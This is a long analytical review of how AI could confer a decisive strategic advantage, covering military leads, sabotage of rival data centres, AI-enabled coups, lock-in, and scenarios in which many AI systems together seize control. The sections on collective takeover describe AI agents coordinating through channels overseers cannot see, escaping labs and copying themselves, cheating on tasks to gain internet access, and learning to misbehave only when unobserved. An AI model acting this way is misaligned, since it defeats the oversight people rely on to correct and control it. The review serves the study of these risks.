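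The Gulf War shows what better weapons can do to an army, but it is weaker evidence about whether they allow domination, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition left its government in power.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if military capability improved extremely rapidly or in a sudden leap. If it improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. They could also see where the leader's project was heading and intervene before it got there. Even if capability improved rapidly, the developer would still have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

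This is a good argument against a decisive advantage in a slow takeoff, but it doesn't rule one out in a smooth, fast takeoff, because a rival needs time to copy a system as well as a sequence of slightly weaker systems to learn from.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that a decisive advantage may require a large gap on a numbered scale of AI capability, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas people who favour a race seem to imagine some level N at which AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone at level N − 1.

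Whether such a gap opens depends on whether the follower stays the same amount of time behind the leader or the same amount of research progress behind. Suppose AI advances one level every two months and the follower is three months behind, or one and a half levels. If research then speeds up tenfold, a follower that stays three months behind will be 15 levels behind, while one that stays the same amount of progress behind will still be one and a half levels behind.

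The follower could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced government hackers. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft would be easy, and considers it one of China's clearest routes to catching up unless the laboratories improve their security.

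But one theft would not help for long. In the fast case above, the leader rises a level every six days, so a model stolen a month ago is already five levels behind. The thief also needs chips to run it on, and China has only about a seventh of America's AI computing capacity.

The leader's armed forces might be slow to use what its laboratories invent. Many of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought adoption would matter more than the technology itself. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite the view that military strength depends mostly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which an army can't get from better software alone.

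Hacking and intelligence analysis are the exceptions, because they need little new hardware. Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of only months is most plausible in those areas and much less plausible for missile defence or an army of robots.

### Sabotage before the advantage is complete

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will disable any rival AI project that seems likely to give its owner a strategic monopoly or to escape its owner's control. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

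A state would start with spying and then move to covert sabotage, for example by bribing or blackmailing an employee to corrupt the training data. It could then launch overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. If those failed, it could fire missiles at the data centre or threaten something unrelated to AI. Burying the data centres would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

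Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the situation great powers are already in. To make it safer, they propose that states agree on which acts of sabotage count as more serious than others, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them. The standoff is supposed to buy time for such agreements, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect it to last for decades.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that deterrence is the default. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he argues that it works only if all the governments involved take superintelligence seriously, know that the others do too, and believe that a rival would strike. They have little historical reason to believe that, since nobody stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons. He also thinks sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, and that it isn't clear what the delay would achieve.

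Delays caused by sabotage might help a rival considerably if the leader is only a few months ahead. A three-month delay would erase a three-month lead in AI models, at least until the leader pulled ahead again. It would do far less to reduce an American lead of about two years in computing power. To remove that lead, China would have to destroy chips or chip factories, which is much closer to war.

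Sabotage may also get harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI to help developers fix weaknesses in their own software, which could leave missiles as the only effective threat. Better algorithms and chips would also keep reducing the need for large data centres, making the targets smaller and easier to hide. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous models, yet weak enough for governments to see and sabotage each other's projects.

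A gradual takeoff makes deterrence harder because it gives rivals no obvious moment to strike. Each new model is only slightly better than the last, and no government wants to risk a war over a slight improvement. Katzke and Futerman expect a project to build superintelligence to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That would be true of a secret compound in the desert, but it seems doubtful if companies use the same data centres to serve customers and to automate their own research.

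### Preventive war and coalitions

If sabotage fails, a rival that believes it will soon lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the new AI is ready. Katzke and Futerman think it might choose a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping that neither side would let the fighting become nuclear. Leaders' public statements can make an attack more likely. The historian Niall Ferguson notes that in May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, close to the lead Aschenbrenner considers decisive.

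A country could target the supply of chips rather than an AI project. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) thinks China's most obvious move would be to take control of Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might do this without invading, by starting to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist.

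Weaker states can also combine against the leader. This helps most with things they can add together, such as money, chips and nuclear arsenals. An attacker that could disarm either Russia or China might not be able to disarm both at once. But an alliance does much less to make up for obsolete weapons. Ten armies like Iraq's would still have been unable to stop the US-led coalition's aircraft.

An alliance can also create the decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States and other democracies will keep a healthy lead and use it to impose safety rules on everyone else. If that worked, a coalition would have settled who controls the world's most important technology, though perhaps not permanently.

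None of these responses clearly removes the decisive juncture. They can move it earlier, to when rivals must decide whether to strike, which might be months or years before the leader could dominate anyone. If rivals strike successfully, the leader loses its advantage and the race starts again. If they wait too long, it may become too late to stop the leader, even though no fighting has taken place. Gradual progress gives rivals more warning, but it also makes it easier to keep postponing the decision.

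Katzke and Futerman describe the AI race more hopefully, as a *trust dilemma* in which each state prefers that nobody races and races only if it expects others to. If they are right, states that could verify each other's restraint would have no reason to strike. Aschenbrenner considers an agreement not to race extremely unstable, because anyone who broke it could reach superintelligence first. They disagree partly about how quickly a state that cheated could gain a decisive lead, which again depends on the speed of takeoff.

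### The American atomic monopoly

The American atomic monopoly lasted from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Some people wanted the United States to use its bombs before the Soviet Union caught up. Even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

Winter-Levy argues that the United States held back because its leaders did not want another war or to look like the aggressor, and did not think the public would accept a surprise attack. On this reading, a government can have an enormous advantage and decline to use it. But if the United States couldn't have conquered the Soviet Union, the monopoly was never a DSA, and the case shows only that one superior weapon may not be enough. The same four years can't be strong evidence both that superior technology fails to bring domination and that governments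 choose not to dominate when they can.

The case for restraint might also be weaker with AI. American leaders presumably held back from using the bomb largely because it would have killed huge numbers of civilians. Aschenbrenner imagines AI that could switch off a rival's nuclear weapons from a distance. A president who would never have bombed Moscow might be willing to use such an AI, especially if a dictatorship would otherwise get the same ability first. But if the only way to disarm a rival is to use hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, as Winter-Levy describes, the old reasons for restraint apply in full.

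Ferguson compares the present to the years of the American atomic monopoly, because an American company had a model, Claude Mythos, that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. He thinks American restraint in the late 1940s was striking, but doubts that China will count on similar restraint now. The comparison already looks a little dated, since a Chinese model now has strong hacking abilities too. The Soviet Union could also respond to the American bomb by building its own, while a country that expected the gap to keep widening would have more reason to attack.

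### Capturing a state from inside

Nuclear weapons don't protect a state from people who already control part of it. A government can't credibly threaten to bomb its own capital, and a group that takes over the government gets its army and nuclear weapons without having to overcome either. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined AI-enabled coups of this kind in a 2025 paper. Kokotajlo had already suggested that a company might capture the American government instead of fighting it.

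A would-be dictator today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign or leak, and crowds can fill the streets. Aschenbrenner describes how AI could remove this need for cooperation. A single leader could control robotic soldiers and police programmed to obey perfectly, while other AI systems monitored every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He worries mostly about existing dictatorships, but the same systems would work for anyone who gained control of them in a democracy.

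Seizing a government from within takes a smaller technological lead than conquering other countries, because the plotters need an advantage only over the people at home who could stop them, not a lead of years over foreign armies. That advantage may come from access to a system rather than from having a better one. If a state's armed forces all used the same AI, whoever could secretly change its instructions might take over with no lead at all over other countries. A company with a model that nobody else can use might need to keep it to itself for only a few months, if it could use that time to gain influence over the government or get its own systems into the army.

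Racing could make this easier. Katzke and Futerman argue that any AI powerful enough to defeat foreign militaries would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, and that a race encourages governments to build it quickly and in secret. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note that a state could win an AI race but be unable to keep its own politics stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest studying whether a standoff like MAIM would also concentrate power in this way.

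The slow adoption that Danzig complained about gives some protection against a coup, because as long as an army depends on human soldiers, many of them have to cooperate for a coup to succeed. Each task that the army hands over to AI reduces the number of people who must cooperate, and a government that fears falling behind a rival has a strong reason to hand over more.

A coup in Washington or Beijing would not by itself settle control of the world, because the captured state would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. It would do so only if that state already had a decisive advantage or later gained one. The coup would then have determined who could use that advantage, perhaps long before anyone abroad felt the effects.

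## When many AI systems together could take control

AI systems could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as a group even if their owners were evenly matched rivals, because together the systems might be more powerful than the people they work for.

### Critical tries

Yudkowsky has warned that people must get alignment (making AI systems want what their developers intend) right on the "first critical try", because a bad enough failure leaves nobody to try again. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, asked when such a try would happen. He defined a *critical try* as an occasion when AI systems could take control if they tried, so safety depends on their not trying. Before the first one, people can survive building an AI with bad motives, because they can still stop it.

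A critical try can be very safe. Carlsmith gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker won't get to learn from the mistake, but bottled water almost never does. Someone who thinks AI systems will almost certainly have good motives could accept that critical tries are coming and not worry much. (Carlsmith doesn't try to settle how likely bad motives are.)

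People may not know when a critical try is happening, and there may be no exact first one. If this year's best AI would have a 2% chance of successfully taking control and next year's would have a 10% chance, the world enters the dangerous period gradually.

### Four types of DSA

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI agents could end human control.

| Type of DSA | What it requires | How people could avoid it | What must go wrong |
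|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could take over without help from other agents | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent | That agent tries |
| Coordination | Several agents could take over together, and are able to coordinate | Rely less on AI agents to restrain other agents, and keep agents from coordinating | All of them try, and they coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if several agents sought power within a short period, even separately | Rely less on AI agents (stopping coordination is not enough) | All of them seek power at nearly the same time |
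| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next one | All of them seek power over the longer period, and people fail to contain the early attempts |

In the last two cases the agents don't need a common plan. One might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across server farms in one country, and another, with no information about the first, might do the same elsewhere months later. They could even be fighting each other. Carlsmith admits that this stretches the word "strategic".

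A unilateral DSA is probably the easiest of these to prevent, and Carlsmith thinks people should aim to prevent it. But if they fail, a single bad agent is enough to cause disaster. A short-term correlation DSA is the hardest to prevent, but it leads to disaster only if many agents go wrong at about the same time.

Carlsmith counts copies of an AI as a single agent if they share an origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. Copies that each care only about their own fate are many agents, just as a selfish person's clones would be rivals. A million copies of one company's model could therefore have a unilateral DSA while working for a million different customers, if they all sought the same outcome.

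### When only AI can restrain AI

The most important step in Carlsmith's argument is that the usual way of preventing a unilateral DSA can replace one kind of critical try with another. Suppose a developer builds an agent, A, so capable that only other powerful agents, B, C and D, can restrain it. B might defend computer networks against A's hacking, C might check A's work for sabotage that no person could spot, and D might run an army that can match A's. No single agent could then take over, but all four together might be able to.

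The claim about power follows almost automatically, because if people and their ordinary defences can't stop AI system A alone, they can't stop it with three allies, B, C and D. The allies might not even have to attack anyone, since A could win if they stopped guarding against it.

The agents may be unable to coordinate without a way to communicate that people aren't watching, and they may not have one. Carlsmith thinks that denying them one could be an important defence while AI is only somewhat more capable than people, but he doubts that it would work against far more capable agents. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that swarms of OpenAI agents already coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and get internet access, though those agents all came from one company.

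The agents may also not want to rebel together. In the comments on a 2019 post by Christiano, one reader argued that AI systems with a lot of influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police one another. The reader added that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, yet nobody worries about that. Another reader replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any strong agreement. This reader argued that most leaders today hold back because a coup would gain them nothing they want, while AI systems with different goals might have more to gain.

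*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, makes a more hopeful case for having many AI systems. If each superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, a world with only one has a 10% chance of being safe. In a world with many, about a tenth will be aligned, and that might be enough for people to survive. This assumes that each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If developers all use the same training method, and it has a 10% chance of working, either all the systems are aligned or none are, and having many doesn't help.

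### Defences that don't depend on AI agents

Carlsmith's step also fails if people can restrain A without B, C and D. He suggests a few ways they might, including AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, technology whose workings people can verify, and fields where defence is much easier than attack.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks existing armed forces are a stronger defence than most people in AI safety realise. As a company commander in the US Army, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid, because soldiers kept it offline, guarded it and operated it themselves. AI would have to seize such equipment, build its own weapons, or persuade or frighten commanders into standing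 down.

Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them.

Steckler is probably right about the present. Christiano, who worries about takeover far more than Steckler does, said in the 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people would probably have been fine if every system trained with deep learning had turned on them at once. So the two disagree mainly about how much people will hand over to AI, and how soon. Generals may hand over control sooner than the cavalry example suggests if they fear falling behind a rival.

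AI systems may also not have to defeat an organized army. Christiano expects a takeover to come soon after it becomes possible. Because humanity isn't united, that would be well before robots could defeat a united humanity. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's more recent account of how this might work. An AI could recruit human allies and set people with different aims against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. The crews of Steckler's helicopters might then not know whom to fight, even though they could still fly.

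### How gradual deployment reaches the threshold

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) explains how the world could get to this point without any leap in AI ability. Developers search through huge numbers of possible AI systems and keep those that perform well. Some of those may seek influence, and training won't necessarily remove them, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. At first they gain it by being useful, making money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, and people deal with it. Meanwhile, people rely more and more on these systems.

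Christiano calls the failure of many AI systems at once a *correlated automation failure*. Eventually people could not recover from one. At that point, a system that used to gain the most by behaving well might gain more from a breakdown that leaves it in charge of what remains.

Christiano expects the breakdown to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems go wrong, which changes conditions for the others, and more of them go wrong in turn. It might look much like an ordinary disaster, except that afterwards people would face powerful systems they could not get rid of. Or there might be no visible disaster at all. Generals might give an order one day and find that nothing happens. (The same post also describes a slower loss of influence that involves no such breakdown.)

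In the 2023 talk, Christiano described the economy in which he expects this to happen. AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most financial trades and would fight any war. Few people understand these fields in detail any more, so AI systems do most of the work of catching other AI systems' bad behaviour. If AI's economic impact doubled every year, it would grow from billions of dollars to trillions in about ten years, and no year would look like a jump from the one before.

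He added that even his optimistic futures include a point at which AI systems acting together could take control. In those futures, people reach that point only once they have good reason to believe that the systems won't try to. On this view, wide deployment leads to a critical try in good futures as well as bad ones, and safety depends on being ready for it.

Relying on AI systems would also be hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano compared it to delegating the world's work to 100 billion employees. By then nobody else could do the work, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

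One reader who came back to the 2019 post found it too vague and became less confident in the scenario as a result. The complaint is fair, because the post doesn't specify whether the systems would need to control armies or infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to keep people from dealing with them one at a time.

### Ten systems

A simple example shows why it matters so much whether failures are correlated. Suppose ten AI systems run essential services, and people lose control if at least six defect in the same month. Each has a 5% chance of defecting in a given month, independently of the others. The chance of losing control that month is

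P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 10

which is about 3 in a million.

If all ten systems also share a flaw that has a 2% chance each month of making them all defect, the monthly chance of losing control rises to about 2%, roughly 7,000 times as high as without the flaw. The table shows this result and a few variations.

| Assumption | Chance that at least six defect |
|---|---|
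| Independent defections, within one month | about 3 in a million |
| A shared flaw that can move all ten | 2.0% |
| Two families of five systems, each with its own 2% flaw | 0.9% |
| Three families of four, three and three, each with its own 2% flaw | 0.2% |
| No flaw, but each other system has a 20% chance of joining once any defects | 1.2% |
| Independent defections, within six months | 2.6% |

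AI systems trained in the same way could share a flaw. Developers often reward systems according to how good the results of their actions look. Christiano pointed out in 2023 that punishing a system for bad behaviour can teach it either to behave well or to misbehave only where nobody will notice, and it isn't clear which lesson it will learn. If rival companies all train their systems this way, many of those systems could learn the second lesson without communicating with each other.

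Layers of safeguards can share flaws too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques with seven ways they might fail, and points out that if every technique fails in the same circumstances, using several gives no more protection than using one.

Copied models are a more direct source of correlation. If six of the ten systems run on the same model, whether their owners bought it, downloaded it or stole it, a hidden flaw in that model is enough. Diffusion therefore has two opposite effects. It makes it harder for any one developer to gain a DSA, but it also makes the rivals' systems more alike. The rows for two and three families show how much variety helps. Splitting the systems into two families only halves the risk, because a flaw in one family produces five defectors and there is a 23% chance that at least one of the other five defects by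 itself. With three families, the risk falls by nine tenths. (This assumes that the families' flaws are independent, which is optimistic if their developers all use similar methods.)

The systems can also go wrong together without any shared flaw, because one visible attempt can set off others. Carlsmith gives several reasons. The first attempt might weaken human institutions, making the next more likely to succeed. If people put it down, they might tighten control over all the other systems, giving those systems a reason to act before it was too late. Other systems might join to share in the gains. A war or a natural disaster could have the same effect by giving many systems an opportunity at once.

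The last row of the table shows the difference between Carlsmith's two correlation types. If people can bring a defecting system back under control within a month, six of the ten must defect in the same month to take control. If it takes people six months, the defections can be spread over half a year, and the chance of at least six rises from 0.0003% to 2.6%. Quick repair therefore greatly reduces the risk from independent failures, but it does little against a flaw that makes all ten defect on the same day.

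The example also shows how gradual change can lead to a threshold. Suppose that at first people depend on AI so little that they could recover even if all ten systems defected. As they hand over more work, ten defections become enough to end human control, then nine, then eight. If defections are independent, the monthly risk rises from 1 in 10 trillion when all ten must defect to 3 in a million when six are enough. With the shared flaw, the risk jumps from zero to 2% as soon as ten defections are enough, and hardly changes as the number needed falls to six. Nearly all of the risk therefore appears at one point in a gradual process, possibly without any visible sign.

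### Christiano's warning

Christiano opened a series of three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with even the American president as helpless against them as a private citizen is against the US military. He thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development, making the real risk lower.

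In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a few days later, Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he stressed he was speaking as a private citizen.

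These numbers are only Christiano's judgement, and they are much more pessimistic than his earlier views. In the comments on his 2019 post, he wrote that in his median outcome people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. But Christiano was one of the main people to argue that takeoff would be gradual, and he doesn't think a gradual takeoff has to be safe.

His warning is weaker evidence that many rival systems will take control together. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his main short-term worry, a rapid intelligence explosion. He told his Toronto audience that AI might go from having fairly moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months. That could happen without a jump, but it would leave little time for the wide deployment he described in 2019.

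The scenario he now describes, which *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises, also starts in one place. A swarm of AI agents inside a leading company gains control of the company and copies itself to computers outside it. Billions of copies then take over systems that depend on the internet, and finally overthrow the American government. If all the copies work towards the same outcome, Carlsmith would count them as one agent with a unilateral DSA. Christiano had already written in 2019 that in a fast enough takeoff, the same basic problems would arise inside a single laboratory instead of across the world.

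Like a human coup, an AI takeover of one government would not by itself decide who controls the world. In the comments on the 2019 post, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined a close balance of power in which AI systems take over some countries before the others have solved alignment. The United States and China might fall to their own AI systems and robot armies while Japan's stayed under human control. He thought such halfway outcomes would usually be unstable, but in this case AI-controlled and human-controlled states might both survive and have to deal with each other.

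## How a balance among rivals could end in one lasting settlement

If several powers survive the takeoff and none can defeat the others, they would still have to settle who gets what, and AI might let them make that settlement permanent.

### The singleton hypothesis

In 2005, Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. He calls this the singleton hypothesis.

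He gives several reasons. People once lived in small bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added regional alliances and global institutions. If the trend continues, it ends in a single agency. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might make one easier to set up, though stronger cryptography could make some kinds harder. Independent powers also have problems they may be unable to solve separately, such as arms races, or a race into space that uses up much of what the competitors want. A catastrophe could build support for solving these problems together, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

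The trend toward larger groups is weak evidence that a world state will form. Larger groups often won out because they could beat smaller ones, but a world state would have no rivals to beat. Neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations ever gained the ability to overrule a great power.

A singleton could also form without conquest. Countries could vote to form a world republic. All advanced cultures might come to hold much the same values. Or a moral code that requires its followers to treat one another better than outsiders might spread to everyone, because outsiders would gain by joining. Any of these singletons could contain a huge variety of groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

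But the hypothesis is only about what happens eventually, so if values converged over thousands of years, there might be no decisive juncture at all. A singleton's values could also change, which is why the physicist Jess Riedel, in a definition from *What is lock-in?*, says that values are locked in when an AI singleton holds them and they stay stable. Lock-in can also happen without a singleton. If many groups sent colonists into space in different directions, it might never again be possible to coordinate them, which would permanently rule out a singleton.

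### How an institution could outlast its founders

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argue that very long-lasting institutions would be feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They mostly leave open whether anyone would do this.

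They start with the reasons that governments have fallen. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders die, and their successors have other ideas. New technology can favour new values, as the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Soldiers and officials rebel, or stand aside while others do. (Death may matter less than one would expect. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would last only about four years longer if nobody aged.)

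AGI could weaken each of these causes. It could also preserve the founders' intentions much better than a written constitution, which doesn't cover cases they never considered. An institution could store AI minds that understood those intentions in detail, and ask them about each new case. Backups would protect these minds. If an institution kept five copies and each had an independent 1% chance of damage, the chance of losing a majority would be about 1 in 100,000. With 11 copies, it would be less than 1 in 2 billion. An earthquake could destroy several copies in one building, so the institution would have to spread them around the world.

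Loyalty is harder to secure. AGI could replace the soldiers and officials who might rebel, but only if its developers could give it the intended goals and stop those goals from drifting as it learned. A dominant institution would find this easier because it wouldn't need superhuman AI and, with no rivals to keep up with, could use slow and expensive checks. In an unclear case, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, give each a different summary of the evidence, and compare their verdicts. If some argument kept changing the copies' values, it could keep its AI away from that argument. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technology. Finnveden and colleagues think such methods would more likely than not eliminate internal sources of drift, but they are less sure of this than of the rest of their argument.

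Ordinary people could still rebel, so the paper also estimates the cost of watching everyone. In 2022, chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. Using them to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, far more than the average person produces. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the yearly cost would be between $300 and $15,000 ten years later. According to the paper, an institution probably wouldn't need so much surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or escaping into space.

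All of this assumes that an institution already dominates the world. The argument explains how a settlement could last, but not why rivals would reach one.

### Staying in power long enough to stay longer

The philosopher William MacAskill takes up the same subject in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He calls an effect *path-dependent* if it could easily have turned out otherwise, and *persistent* if it lasts for a good part of civilisation's lifetime. He prefers these terms to "lock-in", which suggests that nobody can change things, because he thinks the powerful might be able to but never want to.

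A settlement among rivals could last for several reasons. Rulers could live indefinitely, as digital minds or through better medicine. They could design the AI systems and children who came after them to share their views, so they wouldn't need secret police. They could also edit their own minds so that no evidence would change their beliefs. And once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no new invention would upset the order.

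A regime wouldn't need all this at the beginning. If it could make itself secure for 10 years, it could use that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

A balance among rivals can end in one lasting settlement only if the risk of losing power keeps falling. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of losing power in its first 10 years, and that each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries half the risk. Its chance of never losing power is about 81%. If the periods still double in length but the risk stays at 10% in each, the government will eventually fall, though it has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years.

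The point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. An emergency government meant to last ten years, formed during a gradual takeoff, might be the decisive juncture, even if everyone who agreed to it expected to revisit the arrangement.

MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in how good the future will be, a measure of how much is still open, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That would be a huge effect for one century, but two thirds of the variance would remain, so he is far from expecting a single settlement to decide everything.

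### When treaties can enforce themselves

Today a government that signs a treaty can cheat, withdraw, or wait until it is stronger and demand better terms. Treaties therefore tend to last only as long as the balance of power behind them.

MacAskill suggests that AI might change this, because two countries could align all their military and police AI with the treaty and verify each other's systems by examining their inner workings. No existing tool is reliable enough for this, and one hidden data centre might be enough to break the deal. But if verification worked, the terms would hold even after one side became much stronger. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that rivals with different values could jointly design an AI that represents their compromise, and give that AI the military power to enforce the compromise.

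The signing would then be a decisive juncture if the treaty settled each side's long-run power, because who grew faster afterwards would no longer matter. Consider again the two economies that start with 60% and 40% of output. By the end of that example, the larger had 98% if there was no copying and 54% if copying sped up along with growth. Suppose its leaders think these outcomes equally likely, and also see a one-in-four chance of a war that leaves both sides with nothing. If they wait, their expected share is

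0.75 × (98% + 54%) / 2 = 57%

The smaller side's expected share is only 18%. Both sides would do better to accept a permanent 60–40 split at the start. But if nobody could enforce the split, the smaller side would have little reason to trust it, since the larger side could break it once it had 98%.

The bargain depends heavily on the risk of war. If that risk were one in ten, the larger side could expect a 68% share from waiting and would hold out for better terms. Nuclear deterrence could therefore make a permanent settlement more likely by giving the stronger side a reason to settle.

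The effects of a settlement could depend heavily on details of its text, such as the voting rules. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how a coalition of countries should vote if it builds the first AGI, since such a project might grow into a de facto world government. Under one person, one vote, a country could take over by creating digital citizens faster than anyone else. The note therefore recommends fixed voting weights, but acknowledges that these could end up far out of proportion to population.

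### Dividing up the solar system

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly everything anyone might eventually own is still unclaimed. A country that collected a thousandth of the sun's output would have over a million times the energy of all the sunlight that falls on Earth.

In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson argues that the first division of space resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country claims 90% of the solar system while it has 90% of world output. Once its growth levels off, other countries can copy everything it knows, but they will still have only a tenth of the resources.

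If every country claims space in proportion to its economy, their relative shares don't change, so a dominant country stays dominant but no other country becomes so. Space would make a country dominant only if a modest economic lead won it a disproportionate share, for example if 60% of world output were enough to claim more than 90% of the solar system. Davidson finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle it. Rivals who expected this would have strong reason to resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

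*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a small head start might be enough. It imagines a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors that orbit the sun and power the mining and manufacturing of more collectors. One published plan takes 31 years to gather the material, with 99% of it arriving in the last four. The post estimates that a leader's collectors would cover 80 times their original area after four years, so if the leader had started with $500 million, a rival starting then would need $40 billion to catch up. The leader might also place its collectors closer to the sun, where they would shade everyone else's.

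These figures are one person's rough estimates, and $40 billion is not much for a great power that thinks its independence is at stake. Building and launching that many collectors in time might be harder than paying for them. A commenter doubted that anyone would get a year's head start, because every power with the technology would know how much it would lose by waiting and would begin at once. Davidson questioned whether the space race would add much, since growth on Earth might already have produced a winner.

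A leader might do better by stopping others from leaving Earth. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* introduced a discussion of this between Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. Even if no space race happens, the prospect of one could shape a bargain between the United States and China.

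A cruder method would be to leave first and then fill the orbits behind with sand or ball bearings. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* concludes that this probably wouldn't work. Debris could ruin the most useful orbits for satellites, but rockets could still get through under all but worst-case assumptions, especially with better shielding. There may be much better ways to block launches.

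Other stars raise the same problem on a larger scale. MacAskill notes that sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy might take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets one first can keep it. The rule for allocating them, whether by auction or first come, first served, could then fix the balance of power indefinitely.

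Governments have hardly begun to write such rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Space* (2025) warns that the drafters of the current treaties did not anticipate so many actors, now more than ninety countries plus private companies, and that no single international body can manage even space traffic. Countries may set precedents before they agree on rules. According to the Belfer Center's *New Space Race*, the first country to reach a place like the Moon's south pole can gain influence over later access and the use of resources there.

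### Why a settlement might not be final

Somebody has to want a permanent arrangement, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost no one would choose to build an institution they couldn't later change. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* he discusses lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case. He calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

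One reply is that people only need to enter a permanent arrangement once. If the world has a 1% chance each year of entering an arrangement that never ends, the chance of having entered one is 63% after a century and over 99.99% after a thousand years. But this assumes that the yearly chance doesn't shrink towards zero. The argument is also better support for lock-in at some point than for lock-in during an AI takeoff.

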